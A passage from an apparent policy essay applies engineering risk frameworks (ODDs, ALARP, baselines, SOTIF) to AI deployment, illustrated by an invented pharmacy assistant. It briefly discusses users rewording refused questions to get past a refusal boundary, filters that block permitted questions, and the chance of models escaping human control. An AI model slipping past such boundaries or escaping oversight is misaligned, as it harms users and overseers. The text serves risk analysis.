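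Bensalem and colleagues claim that an agent needs at least three layers, because some facts become available only later than others. This is convincing for the first two layers. An instruction in a system prompt can't establish whether a pharmacist will be on duty at nine this evening, so something else has to check the rota at the time. The third layer was meant for machines that move, and it is of little use for an assistant that can only read a database and draft text.

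### Whether language has an edge

The main objection to writing an ODD for a language model is that no instrument measures how far a question is from the subject of storing medicines, whereas a car can measure rain in centimetres an hour. The wording of a question is an unreliable measure of that distance. "Can I take two of these tonight?" and "Can I take twelve of these tonight?" differ by one word, but the second may be an emergency. "Is a glass of wine all right with this?" and "Does alcohol affect this medicine?" share almost no words but mean nearly the same thing.

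Bensalem and colleagues encounter the problem in their own proposal. They want a guarantee to weaken gradually as conditions move away from those assumed, which requires a measure of distance. They concede that nobody has such a measure for the meanings that language models handle. Existing methods can certify that a model withstands small changes to the text, but even a small change can greatly alter what the text means.

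The objection does not apply to every row of the ODD. Half of the assistant's table concerns tools, conversation length, opening hours and the age of a database, which software can count or look up. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) suggests a way to handle some of the other rows. It defines an aeronautical ODD by the parameters of the data a system receives, instead of by driving-style scenarios. For the assistant, such parameters could include which medicines a message names, how many it names and whether it mentions a dose. These parameters capture meaning only crudely, but a message that names a medicine outside the list of 400 is outside the domain whatever else it contains.

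The boundaries of a driving domain are also somewhat arbitrary. Someone had to decide that moderate rain begins at 0.25 centimetres an hour. In the parking example, the algorithm's learned rules exclude speeds just above 43.79 km/h but allow some speeds above 56.64 km/h, a boundary that no engineer would have drawn by hand. The pharmacy chain could set its boundary in a similar way. Pharmacists would label several thousand real questions as inside or outside the domain, and the chain would train a classifier on some of them and measure its errors on the rest. The chain could treat any question on which two pharmacists disagree as outside.

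This gives the chain a boundary with a known leak rate, which is all it needs for its calculation. However, the chain has to test every medicine, because good answers about 399 of them are weak evidence about the 400th. An engineer working with a physical scale can skip some of the range, since a car that performs well in light rain and in heavy rain will probably manage in between.

A leak rate also depends on who is asking. People who get a refusal can reword the question until they get an answer, whereas rain does not change in response to the boundary. This is mostly a nuisance for the pharmacy, because few customers have a reason to disguise a question about their own tablets. It is a much bigger problem for a developer worried about biological weapons, because the people it most needs to keep out are also the most likely to disguise their questions. A leak rate measured on ordinary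 users is therefore a very poor guide to how often those people would get an answer.

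## Applying ALARP to a model with many uses

An operational design domain describes where a system may operate, but not how much risk people there should have to tolerate. In Britain, the usual standard is that a risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means an organisation has to keep reducing it until a further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth.

ALARP looks useful for general-purpose models because a developer can weigh each safeguard against its cost without knowing the total risk from every use. But British regulators combine ALARP with an upper limit on risk and have never relied on it alone. Developers of general-purpose models still mostly choose their own limits.

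### The legal duty

The rule comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment about whether a mine's owner should have done more to secure an underground road where a miner had died. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's nuclear regulator, quotes the central passage in *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024). The court weighed the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner may leave the risk alone only by showing that the sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to it. *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2020), from the pipeline operators' association UKOPA, quotes another passage, under which cost carries less weight as the risk rises.

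The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 made this a general duty for employers in Great Britain, who must protect their employees, and anyone else their work affects, "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates most workplaces, treats that phrase and ALARP as the same test in *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, its advice for sites with major hazards. If the pharmacy chain in the running example is British, it presumably already owes this duty to its customers.

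The test in ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* is what more an organisation could do and why it should not do it, and the organisation has to give the reasons. Inspectors do not usually start with calculations.

### The three regions and their figures

In 1988 HSE published a document on the tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations, following a recommendation by Sir Frank Layfield. It became the basis for a framework with three regions. Risks in the top region are unacceptable except in extraordinary circumstances. Risks in the middle region are tolerable if they are ALARP. Risks in the bottom region are broadly acceptable, so regulators normally spend little time on them. ONR uses "tolerate" to mean living with a risk for the sake of some benefit while keeping it under review and reducing it where possible.

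HSE later extended the framework to other industries in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. The two regulators draw the boundaries as follows.

| Regulator | Risk | Unacceptable above | Broadly acceptable below |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSE | Death of a worker | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in a million a year |
| HSE | Death of a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in a million a year |
| HSE | One accident that kills 50 or more people | 1 in 5,000 a year | No figure |
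| ONR | Death of a person on or off a nuclear site, from radiation in accidents there | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in a million a year |
| ONR | Accidents at a nuclear site that kill 100 or more people | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in 10 million a year |

The individual figures are for one person over one year. Koessler and colleagues give the nuclear limit per plant-year, and Ziosi and colleagues repeat it, but in ONR's table the limit is for a person's yearly risk from accidents at the whole site, so two reactors on one site share it. The figures may soon change, since ONR is revising the principles that contain them and expected to publish the final version in December 2026, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026).

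Most of these boundaries are policy, but the duty to reduce risk is law and applies in all three regions. A risk can therefore be ALARP but unacceptable if it is still too high when nobody can reduce it further at a reasonable cost. A broadly acceptable risk can also fail to be ALARP if someone has ignored a cheap improvement.

To place the medication assistant in a region, the chain needs to know how often each customer uses it. Suppose the assistant only just meets the chain's limit of one serious harm per million questions, and one serious harm in ten is fatal. A customer who asks five questions a year has a one in two million chance of dying from an answer that year, which is broadly acceptable. A patient on many medicines who asks 100 questions a year has a one in 100,000 chance, which is in the middle region. ONR normally considers the most exposed person, so the chain should use the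 one in 100,000 figure.

Individual risk figures are a poor guide to total harm when a model has very many users. If 100 million people each ask five such questions a year, each has the same one in two million risk, but about 50 of them die a year. Limits for large accidents do not cover these deaths either, because they happen separately. The ALARP comparison includes them all, because the value of a safeguard includes every death it prevents.

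### Gross disproportion worked through

Keep the assistant at its limit, where the pharmacist misses ten dangerous answers a year and one of them causes serious harm. The chain considers paying a second pharmacist £300,000 a year to read the answers again. This person would catch six of the ten missed answers and so avert 0.6 serious harms a year. If the chain values each serious harm at £200,000, the yearly benefit is

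0.6 × £200,000 = £120,000.

The chain would reject the check under an ordinary cost-benefit comparison, which uses a disproportion factor of 1. With a factor of 3, it has to spend up to £360,000, so it must adopt the check even though its total risk was already within the limit.

The decision depends heavily on the factor, which no court has fixed. ONR still uses the values that John Locke, a former head of HSE, suggested at the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station: up to 3 for risks to workers, about 2 for low risks to the public, and around 10 for higher risks to the public. The second pharmacist costs 2.5 times the benefit, so the chain could refuse the check if it used the risk to an average customer, but might have to adopt it if it used the risk to the patient with 100 questions.

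What ALARP requires also depends on which options are considered. ONR expects organisations to consider partial measures, and the second pharmacist could read only the answers about the 50 riskiest medicines. If this costs £90,000 and averts 0.5 harms, worth £100,000, the chain must do it at any factor of 1 or more. Extending the check to all medicines would cost another £210,000 and avert only 0.1 more harms, worth £20,000. The extra cost is more than ten times the extra benefit, so the chain may stop at the partial check, even though the full check would have been compulsory if nobody had thought of the partial one.

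ONR ignores whether an organisation can afford a measure, so a start-up has to meet the same standard as a large company. HSE subtracts the organisation's gains from the cost of the measure (*HID's approach to ALARP decisions*). If a check cost £380,000 but saved the chain £40,000 in complaints, the net cost would be £340,000 and the chain would have to adopt it at a factor of 3.

### Whose costs and benefits count

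A safeguard for a general-purpose model may be worth its cost across all the companies that use the model, even if no single company could justify it. Suppose the developer could train the model to avoid the six mistakes, at a cost of £5 million a year. The benefit to one pharmacy chain is still £120,000, so at a factor of 3 the chain would not have to spend more than £360,000. If 100 similar chains use the model, the total benefit is £12 million and the limit rises to £36 million. Retraining costs less than that, so the developer should do it.

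British practice is not entirely clear about which sum to use. ONR does not let a nuclear site cite costs to a neighbouring site as a reason to leave out a safeguard. Each organisation has to consider the risks it controls or can influence, including some that arise outside its own business. Under this rule, a developer that can retrain its model should count the patients of all 100 chains. It need not count uses that nobody could reasonably foresee, but the duty is continuous, so it should include them in the comparison once it learns about them.

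A developer may want to set the benefits it expects from its model, such as faster medical research or a richer country, against the cost of a safeguard. ONR does not accept such arguments in an ALARP case, and gives "keeping the lights on" as an example of a national benefit that it has neither the authority nor the knowledge to weigh. Such benefits help a society decide how much risk to tolerate overall, but do not show that a particular safeguard is too expensive.

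Lost usefulness can still enter the comparison in two ways. One is as lost profit, which ONR accepts as part of the sacrifice if the organisation does not inflate it. If a power station must close for maintenance anyway and a safety measure extends the closure, only the extension counts. Likewise, if extra testing delays a model's release by two weeks, the developer may count two weeks of lost profit but not the value of the whole release.

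A safeguard can also cause harm. ONR expects organisations to consider new risks from a safety measure, including the risk that it activates when it should not. An automatic filter that replaced the second pharmacist might cost the same £300,000 and avert the same 0.6 serious harms, but block 19,600 permitted questions a year. If one blocked customer in 100,000 comes to serious harm, perhaps by skipping a necessary tablet, the filter causes about 0.2 serious harms. The net benefit falls to about £80,000. At a factor of 3, the chain has to spend only about £240,000, so it may reject the filter.

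This leaves out customers who are merely inconvenienced or who never learn something useful. Their loss is not an injury, and it costs the chain nothing unless they take their business elsewhere. The omission is small for a pharmacy. But if a developer's safeguards make a model refuse millions of harmless questions about chemistry or law, the loss to users could be the safeguards' largest drawback, and someone with a wider responsibility than the developer's should weigh it.

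### Good practice that changes within months

Most organisations show that a risk is ALARP by following relevant good practice rather than by calculation. Regulators use this term for the controls that normally make a risk ALARP in similar circumstances. The practice has to be good enough, but the law does not require the best available. ONR gives most weight to officially approved codes of practice, then to regulators' guidance, then to other written standards, and least to an industry's unwritten habits. In novel circumstances, it treats good practice as only a starting point.

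Good practice also changes as technology improves and people learn from accidents. Nuclear operators periodically review old plants against modern standards and look at least ten years ahead, but that is far too slow for language models. In the off-topic tests described earlier, adding one line of text made Llama-3.3 refuse far more disguised questions. Before that result, a company using the model could truthfully say that it knew of no cheap remedy, but afterwards it could no longer use cost as a reason for not acting. An ALARP claim about a model therefore needs a date, and the company has to review the claim whenever a cheap new safeguard appears.

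Someone also has to decide which practices are good. ONR does this for nuclear sites, subject to the courts. When an operator cites past practice, ONR asks for evidence that the practice is still relevant and that people adopted it for safety reasons. A practice shared by AI developers might fail this test, for example if they all tested new models for two weeks because their release schedules allowed no more. Frontier AI also lacks the established standards from which other industries derive their safety requirements, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026).

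Developers also cannot simply reuse old arguments. ONR allows the builder of a series of reactors to use one plant as a template for the next if the overall risk is low and the builder takes account of lessons learned and differences between locations. Similarly, a developer might be able to reuse its argument for a second pharmacy chain that has the same model, safeguards and kinds of question. A new version of the model is a different design, even if it has the same name and price.

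### When the severity has no limit

All these calculations assume that a harm has a finite value. Feakins and colleagues consider a model that has even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. They write that in an ordinary risk assessment, the severity "would appear to be infinite". Any probability above zero multiplied by an infinite severity gives an infinite risk, so the assessment would rank a model with a one in a trillion chance of causing such a catastrophe no better than one with a one in ten chance.

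The York researchers say that ALARP eases this problem. If the organisation responsible for the risk judges that further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement, it may choose to deploy the model anyway. But the comparison contains the same infinity. Write S for the severity in pounds, Δp for the reduction in probability that a safeguard achieves, and k for the disproportion factor. The organisation has to adopt any safeguard that costs less than

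k × Δp × S.

If S is infinite, this amount is infinite for every safeguard that works at all. No finite cost can then be grossly disproportionate, so the organisation must adopt every such safeguard, including leaving the model unreleased. The comparison also can't show which safeguard to adopt first, since they all have the same infinite value.

Putting a finite price on extinction still leaves the value of a safeguard hard to estimate. Suppose, for illustration, that each of eight billion lives is worth £2 million, for a total of £16 quadrillion. A safeguard that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a billion is then worth £16 million, and one that lowers it by one in a million is worth £16 billion. Nobody can currently tell these two probabilities apart for an AI model, so the answer depends largely on who makes the estimate. The price also leaves out future generations. Ziosi and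 colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to safety-critical decisions with this much uncertainty.

The proposal makes more sense if ALARP is mainly a way to question an organisation, which is how ONR uses it. A developer can list what else it could do to prevent a catastrophe, and explain why it has not done each thing, without putting a price on anything. This may well reveal cheap safeguards it has neglected, but it does not show that the remaining risk is low enough for release.

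In British practice, the upper limit serves that purpose. ONR does not allow a cost-benefit analysis to justify an intolerable risk, and the limit avoids the infinity because it applies only to probability. The combined chance of accidents that kill at least 100 people must not exceed one in 100,000 a year, whether the deaths number 100 or a million. If a plant exceeds a limit of this kind, ONR considers closing it, unless closing it would not remove the danger, as with some old stores of nuclear waste. A developer can always avoid the danger of releasing a model by waiting, but once it has published the weights, it is closer to the position of the waste store's owner, because withdrawing the model would not remove the danger.

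ALARP therefore solves the problem only after someone has set a limit for catastrophes, and a limit for 100 deaths is far too crude for extinction. The limit in the safety-case sketch by Buhl and colleagues was only an illustration. Any limit above zero accepts some chance of the worst outcome on behalf of everyone, including people who gain nothing from the model. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to set such risk thresholds. The British nuclear industry has had a similar argument, in which hardly anyone proposed leaving the choice to the operators. The government's advisers concluded that ministers, not individual regulators, should define tolerable risk, as Nuclear Engineering International reported.

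Under the UK government's *Principles and guidelines for the spaceflight regulator in assessing ALARP*, a spaceport applicant must demonstrate that its risks are ALARP, and the regulator then decides separately whether the residual risk is acceptable. Feakins and colleagues are less consistent about who makes the second decision. They write that regulators, users and developers all need to decide how much residual risk to tolerate, but they also leave the decision to accept it to the "risk owner", which for most models would be the developer.

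Even a well-chosen limit would not cover every catastrophe. ONR does not use its risk framework for security, because an intelligent adversary plans ahead and nobody can estimate the frequency of attacks as they can for pump failures. Instead, it judges threats, vulnerabilities and consequences qualitatively. Terrorists who want a model's help with a biological weapon are adversaries of this kind, so the British figures offer little guidance on one of the catastrophes that worry AI developers most. Many developers instead assess a model's marginal risk, which is how much it adds to the existing danger.

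### Vagueness, caution and discretion

Critics have long complained that nobody knows what "gross" means. HSE does not define it, and ONR has no formula for it. The law firm Burges Salmon notes in *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk* that a British court has gone further and called the gross disproportion test an "unjustified gloss" on the words of the law. The lack of a definition matters in the invented check, where a factor of 2 and a factor of 3 lead to opposite decisions.

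One reply is that regulators can narrow the range of disproportion factors if they want to. Ireland's Commission for Energy Regulation, for instance, devotes an appendix of its ALARP guidance to the factor. Another reply is that good practice settles most cases before anyone needs a factor. That reply is much weaker for AI, where good practice is new and no authority comparable to ONR maintains it. A developer could partly compensate by publishing its factor and the value it assigns to each harm before it knows what a safeguard will cost.

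Others argue that ALARP makes organisations too cautious. In its interim report, the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025), which advised the British government, recorded complaints that disputes over "reasonably practicable" encourage risk aversion, which affects cost and time. Its final report, *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), put risk aversion first among three causes of high cost and delay. It recommended regulations that would replace gross disproportion with a test of what is proportionate to the risk. The government accepted all 47 recommendations in March 2026, according to Innovation News Network's *Reforming nuclear regulation* (2026). Wangmo's *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (2026) reported that by the end of September a think tank had found significant progress on only ten, and that clarifications of how to define risk were more than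 90 days late.

Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex reply in *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (Policy Brief, 2026) that the government's plans rest on assumption instead of evidence and play down the risks to safety. Unlike a simple balance, the factor also allows for error in the estimates. The pharmacy chain estimated that the second pharmacist would avert 0.6 harms. If the true number were 1.5, the check would be worth its £300,000 cost, and with a factor of 3 the chain would buy it despite the low estimate. Estimates of harm from AI are usually less certain than those for well-understood machinery, which strengthens the case for a factor well above 1. The critics are right, however, that a large factor does damage if people apply it only to the harms a model causes and ignore those that a safeguard causes.

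The most serious objection to using ALARP for AI is that the developer makes the judgement. British safety law is founded on the principle that "those who create risks are responsible for managing them", as the UK government's *Ways of working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT* puts it. This makes sense because the organisation knows its own system best. But it also means the company that profits from a model estimates the harm, estimates the cost of the safeguard and proposes the disproportion factor. A developer in a hurry could get almost any answer it wanted by adjusting these three numbers slightly.

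In the British nuclear industry, this discretion has limits. The operator must give its reasons in writing, inspectors can reject them, and a court can decide that the operator broke the law. An inspector who doubted the chain's figure of 0.6 could ask for the test results behind it. A developer that applies ALARP voluntarily and shows the calculation only to its own managers has the same discretion without these checks.

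## Judging a model against a baseline

Some industries judge a new system by whether it is at least as safe as what people already use. The existing system's risk becomes the limit, so nobody has to set a tolerable level from scratch, put a monetary value on a life or argue about a disproportion factor. AI developers make a similar comparison when they assess marginal risk, the risk a model adds compared with a chosen baseline. The result depends heavily on the baseline, and a developer of a general-purpose model has at least five to choose from.

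### Three rules from transport

European rail uses a principle called GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "globally at least as good"). *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) explains that it requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. "Globally" means overall, so a new metro line may injure more people at its doors if a reduction in collision injuries makes up for it. The rule suits railways because a new line does much the same job as an old one and operators have long accident records. The rule also tends to get stricter, since each improved line can become the reference for the next.

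Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM), another railway rule, starts from the rate at which people die anyway. It uses the age group with the lowest death rate in developed countries, children between 5 and 15. The railway standard EN 50126 puts that rate at 2 in 10,000 a year and assumes that a person encounters up to 20 technical systems, each of which may add at most a twentieth:

0.0002 / 20 = 0.00001, or one death per 100,000 people a year.

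In the running example, the patient who asks 100 questions a year faces exactly this risk if the assistant only just meets the chain's limit. But the division by 20 works only if people agree on what counts as one system. If the same model also runs the patient's banking app and car, the developer could claim a separate allowance for each of the three products, or the products might have to share one.

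Positive risk balance, the equivalent rule for automated driving, requires the technology to cause less harm overall than human drivers do. Koopman and Widen trace it to a report for Germany's transport ministry, which also proposed other conditions, such as a ban on choosing crash victims by their personal characteristics. The robotaxi companies Waymo and Cruise made the risk balance their main public safety criterion. Koopman and Widen object to using it alone, partly because a comparable human baseline is hard to establish. National crash statistics include drunk drivers, old cars and icy country roads, while a robotaxi may be a new car that drives only in one city.

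The comparison also requires the new system to do the same job as the old one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the pharmacy chain's staff used to answer 200,000 questions a year by telephone, with 20 dangerous answers per million, or four a year. The assistant answers 1,000,000 questions a year, and with a pharmacist checking, five dangerous answers a year reach customers. The rate has fallen by three quarters, but the total has risen. Whether customers are worse off depends on what they did with the other 800,000 questions before the assistant was introduced. If they typed them into a search engine, the assistant may well have prevented harm, but the telephone records don't cover those searches.

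Robotaxis raise the same difficulty. Koopman and Widen point out that public transport is far safer than human driving, so robotaxis as safe as human drivers could still increase deaths by attracting passengers from buses and trains.

### One model, five baselines

Williams and colleagues list four possible baselines for frontier AI: human performance, the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, deserve a separate entry because nobody can withdraw them. The table compares five invented baselines with the running example's model, which gives 50 dangerous answers per million questions without a pharmacist.

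| Baseline | Dangerous answers per million | Difference made by the new model |
|---|---|---|
| A pharmacist answering alone | 20 | 30 more |
| A search engine without AI | 400 | 350 fewer |
| The developer's previous model | 46 | 4 more |
| A competitor's model | 90 | 40 fewer |
| An open-weight model | 150 | 100 fewer |

The developer could truthfully call this model safer or more dangerous than the alternative, depending on which row it used. No row shows that 50 is five times what the chain can accept without a pharmacist.

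The human baseline is the closest to GAMAB, but companies often lack the data for it. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a framework for comparing an AI system with the process it replaces, notes that organisations often don't know how many mistakes the old process made. The outcomes may arrive late or never, checking them may cost too much, and people may have assumed that a long-standing process was safe. The pharmacy chain probably never recorded whether its telephone advice was right. *Position* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) argues that even the human baselines in published model evaluations need more rigour and transparency before the comparisons are very meaningful.

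Percentages can also mislead, so Koessler and colleagues recommend stating the increase in absolute terms. For example, 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks. In the table, a model 10% worse than the developer's previous one would give about five more dangerous answers per million, whereas a model 10% worse than the open-weight one would give 15 more.

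### Fixed and moving baselines in company policies

Anthropic and OpenAI use fixed dates for some of their baselines, so a competitor's release does not change them. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), one test for chemical and biological weapons is how much a model helps a novice compared with unlimited access to "tools available in 2021". The framework's baseline is publicly available resources for the lowest level of cyber risk and expert humans for loss of control. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* gives a world with only "the best AI models as of 2023" as an example of a baseline for novel weapons.

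The companies allow themselves more freedom in choosing safeguards. Under the marginal risk section of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and no comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly" the safeguards it requires of itself. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, it would first confirm that the situation had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that overall risk would not meaningfully increase. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* shows that it was still applying the framework in September 2026.

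Anthropic has changed its position more. Its first policy, in 2023, excluded other companies' language models from the baseline to avoid a race to the bottom. Williams and colleagues found only a narrow exception in that policy, for an "extreme emergency". In October 2024 Anthropic introduced a broader exception for cases where competitors had weaker safeguards, but until it rewrote the policy in February 2026, it remained committed to reducing its models' absolute risk to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. It now says it can't unilaterally follow the recommendations it makes for the whole industry.

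Under the current policy, Anthropic may justify going ahead partly by comparing its own risk with the risk "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If it does so while judging the industry's total risk to be high, its risk report must describe competitors' models and safeguards, explain how the comparison affected the decision, set out the benefits of continuing, and state what Anthropic did to warn the public and encourage regulation. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally approve the report. If the comparison played a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the directors, must also approve it.

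Anthropic also makes two promises about models that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up, and both depend on competitors. It will delay its work as needed to meet a high standard if it is clearly ahead, or if every relevant competitor can argue strongly that its own models are safe. Neither promise applies when a close competitor has weak safeguards, which is when the temptation to lower standards is greatest. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but doesn't commit to doing so.

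In October 2025, Williams and colleagues found that Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon also considered competitors' models, explicitly or implicitly. Microsoft's 2025 framework included "currently available open-weights models" in the comparison. Meta treated a model as critical only if a catastrophe would not happen "without this particular model". Read literally, this rule means that if two companies released equally dangerous models on the same day, neither would be critical.

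### How small steps add up

Suppose a developer accepts any release that adds at most 10% to the risk of the last one. After eight releases, the risk has more than doubled, although every release passed:

1.1^8 = 2.14.

If the pharmacy chain upgrades its assistant each time, and dangerous answers rise by 10% with each upgrade, the 50 a year become 55 after the first. The eighth upgrade brings them to about 107, which is over the limit of 100 that applies with a pharmacist. The chain would hardly notice any single increase, because chance moves a yearly count of 50 up or down by about seven. For the same reason, a rule that allows no increase can still let risk rise gradually if the tests are too small to detect a 10% change.

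A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, while a post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (2025), Alaga and Chen warn that with a post-AI baseline, each new model can look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic and point out that it does not require any one company to be reckless, since several developers can each accept a small increase without anyone adding up the total. Alaga and Chen also reviewed developers' policies and found them inconsistent about which baseline applied.

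A small marginal risk is even less reassuring when the total risk is very high. The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* argues that with three to ten frontier developers, one developer's marginal risk should be only three to ten times lower than the total. A commenter disagreed, giving the example of three developers, each independently at 80%. If that is each one's chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 99.2% with all three and 96% with two, so the third adds only 3.2 percentage points, about a thirtieth of the total. The commenter's arithmetic is right, but it strengthens the case against relying on marginal risk, because a developer with an 80% chance of causing a catastrophe could present its contribution as small.

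A permanent baseline prevents the compounding. If the chain compared every new version with the first one and allowed a 10% increase, it would never accept more than 55 dangerous answers a year. But a fixed date becomes harder to use over time because fewer test subjects will remember how to work with only the tools of 2021. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which baseline they use and prepare to reduce the total risk before it becomes unacceptable. Someone must still decide what total is acceptable, a decision the comparison was supposed to make unnecessary.

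### When the danger is already available

Developers have a reasonable defence of moving baselines. If anyone can download a model that helps with cyberattacks, a company prevents little harm by withholding an equally capable one, and it pays for safeguards that attackers can avoid by using the downloadable model. Anthropic adds that if careful developers paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Its 2026 policy said this situation had not yet arisen. According to Williams and colleagues, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI appears to accept comparisons with open models for security measures, but it is less clear whether companies may use them for safety risks.

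The defence is most convincing for deliberate misuse, but even there it depends on three conditions that Williams and colleagues examine. Attackers must know that the other model can help them. They must be able to switch to it easily, which may not be true of someone who has only used a chatbot and would have to run an open model. And the two models together must be no more useful to them than either alone, which Williams and colleagues consider unlikely.

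The defence that other models already pose the same risk mostly fails for accidents. A pharmacy chain's medication assistant can still harm its customers when a competitor's assistant is just as careless, and if both companies lower their standards, more people receive bad advice. The defence is no better for loss of control. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, a second such model could double the chance that at least one escapes, and the two might interact in ways nobody foresaw.

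A company also has to know how dangerous a competitor's model is and how well that model's safeguards work. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can judge this reliably, since developers keep some safeguards secret and struggle to assess even their own models. For example, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections in 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. A company under commercial pressure may also be tempted to overestimate the competing model's capabilities and underestimate its safeguards, and both errors would help the company justify weakening its own safeguards.

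GAMAB compares a system with the state of the art, whereas a competitor clause lets the least careful company set the standard. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because another airline had killed more people. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the competitor helps, but standards still fall across the industry if every company stays only slightly above the worst. Koessler and colleagues describe a related problem in which each company behaves recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

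Courts may also reject the comparison with a baseline. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker who spends time at five asbestos mines, any two of which would have been enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's operator could argue that the worker would have become ill anyway, but in some jurisdictions all five operators would be liable.

Despite these problems, GovAI, the research centre where Williams works, concludes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make commitments it won't keep. GovAI also worries that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Both points are fair. When a company publishes its reasoning, outsiders can dispute it, but disclosure does not make the remaining risk acceptable.

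### Who is worse off when the average improves

Even a fair comparison with a stable baseline can hide harm to particular people. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 100 people a year, 80 in cars and 20 on foot. Robotaxis then replace those drivers and kill 80 people a year, 40 in cars and 40 on foot. The risk balance is positive because 20 fewer people die each year, but twice as many pedestrians die, many of whom may never have used a robotaxi.

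A better average can also hide new kinds of failure. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that struck a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. The robotaxi stopped, lost track of the pedestrian and then pulled over, dragging them underneath. Koopman and Widen acknowledge that human drivers make every kind of mistake they list. But one group of robotaxis blocked a street because a concert elsewhere in the city had overloaded the mobile phone network, and human drivers rarely all stop at once for a reason like that.

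Some of these failures would not appear in crash statistics. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with its work. Nobody could show definitively that any of them had injured a person, so a comparison of injuries might count them as zero, even though delaying a fire engine puts people at risk. Eleven of the 74 happened around the Tenderloin, a small, disadvantaged district. The US road safety regulator looks for such patterns and can demand a recall over a specific defect. Historically, it has not considered whether the vehicle is safer than human drivers overall.

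The pharmacy chain could miss a similar pattern. With the pharmacist checking, five dangerous answers per million reach customers, compared with 20 by telephone. Suppose a tenth of the questions are in Spanish and four of the five dangerous answers go to Spanish speakers. Spanish speakers then receive 40 dangerous answers per million. If the telephone service was equally good in both languages, their risk has doubled while the average has fallen by three quarters. To detect this, the chain would have to compare the two services separately in each language, and it might need several years of data because there are so few dangerous answers a year.

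A rule that no group may become worse off would be too strict. In the invented city, it would keep the robotaxis off the road, and 20 more people would die each year. A better rule would require the average to improve and limit the risk to any one person, as MEM does. The city could then accept a higher risk for pedestrians, but only up to a limit it had set before the robotaxis arrived.

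## Turning a criterion into test targets with SOTIF

A pharmacy chain that has set a limit on dangerous answers from its assistant still has to find out whether the assistant meets that limit. Carmakers have the same problem with automated driving. Their standard, ISO 21448, covers harm from systems that are working as built, a subject called the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). Under this standard, engineers decide how much risk to accept, then work out how much testing would show that the risk is that low.

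The chain needs to test the medication assistant on about 30,000 representative questions without a dangerous answer if a pharmacist checks every answer, and about 300,000 if nobody does. Neither figure is valid if customers start asking different kinds of questions.

### Harm without a breakdown

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a software fault. But an automated car can also crash when nothing malfunctions. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (Conrad and Schildbach, 2024) gives the example of a cruise control whose radar covers too narrow an area on curved roads, so it detects a slower car too late to brake in time and hits it.

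ISO 21448, published in 2022, defines SOTIF as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards of this kind. It calls their causes functional insufficiencies. An insufficiency of specification is a gap or mistake in the description of what the system should do. For instance, a motorway pilot may mishandle an uncommon road sign because its specification omits that sign. A performance insufficiency is a technical limitation, such as the radar's narrow field of view. Either may do no harm for years until a triggering condition activates it. For the radar, that condition is a slower car ahead on a bend.

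Even then, *STEAM & MoSAFE* explains, a car that fails to brake does harm only if something is in its way and nobody reacts in time. A single missed detection may not matter, because the car can brake harder a moment later, but a long series of them may leave no time to stop.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) reports that ISO 21448 deliberately does not treat these insufficiencies as faults, because they need different remedies. This distinction suits language models, because when a chatbot gives a fluent but wrong answer about a dose, there is usually no breakdown that an engineer could find and repair.

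Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, found that the SOTIF standard never defines "hazardous behaviour", although its definitions of hazard, triggering condition and functional insufficiency all depend on that term. They propose defining it as behaviour that can lead to a hazard, and using the definition of hazard in ISO/IEC Guide 51. These definitions also work for the pharmacy, where the hazardous behaviour is a dangerous answer.

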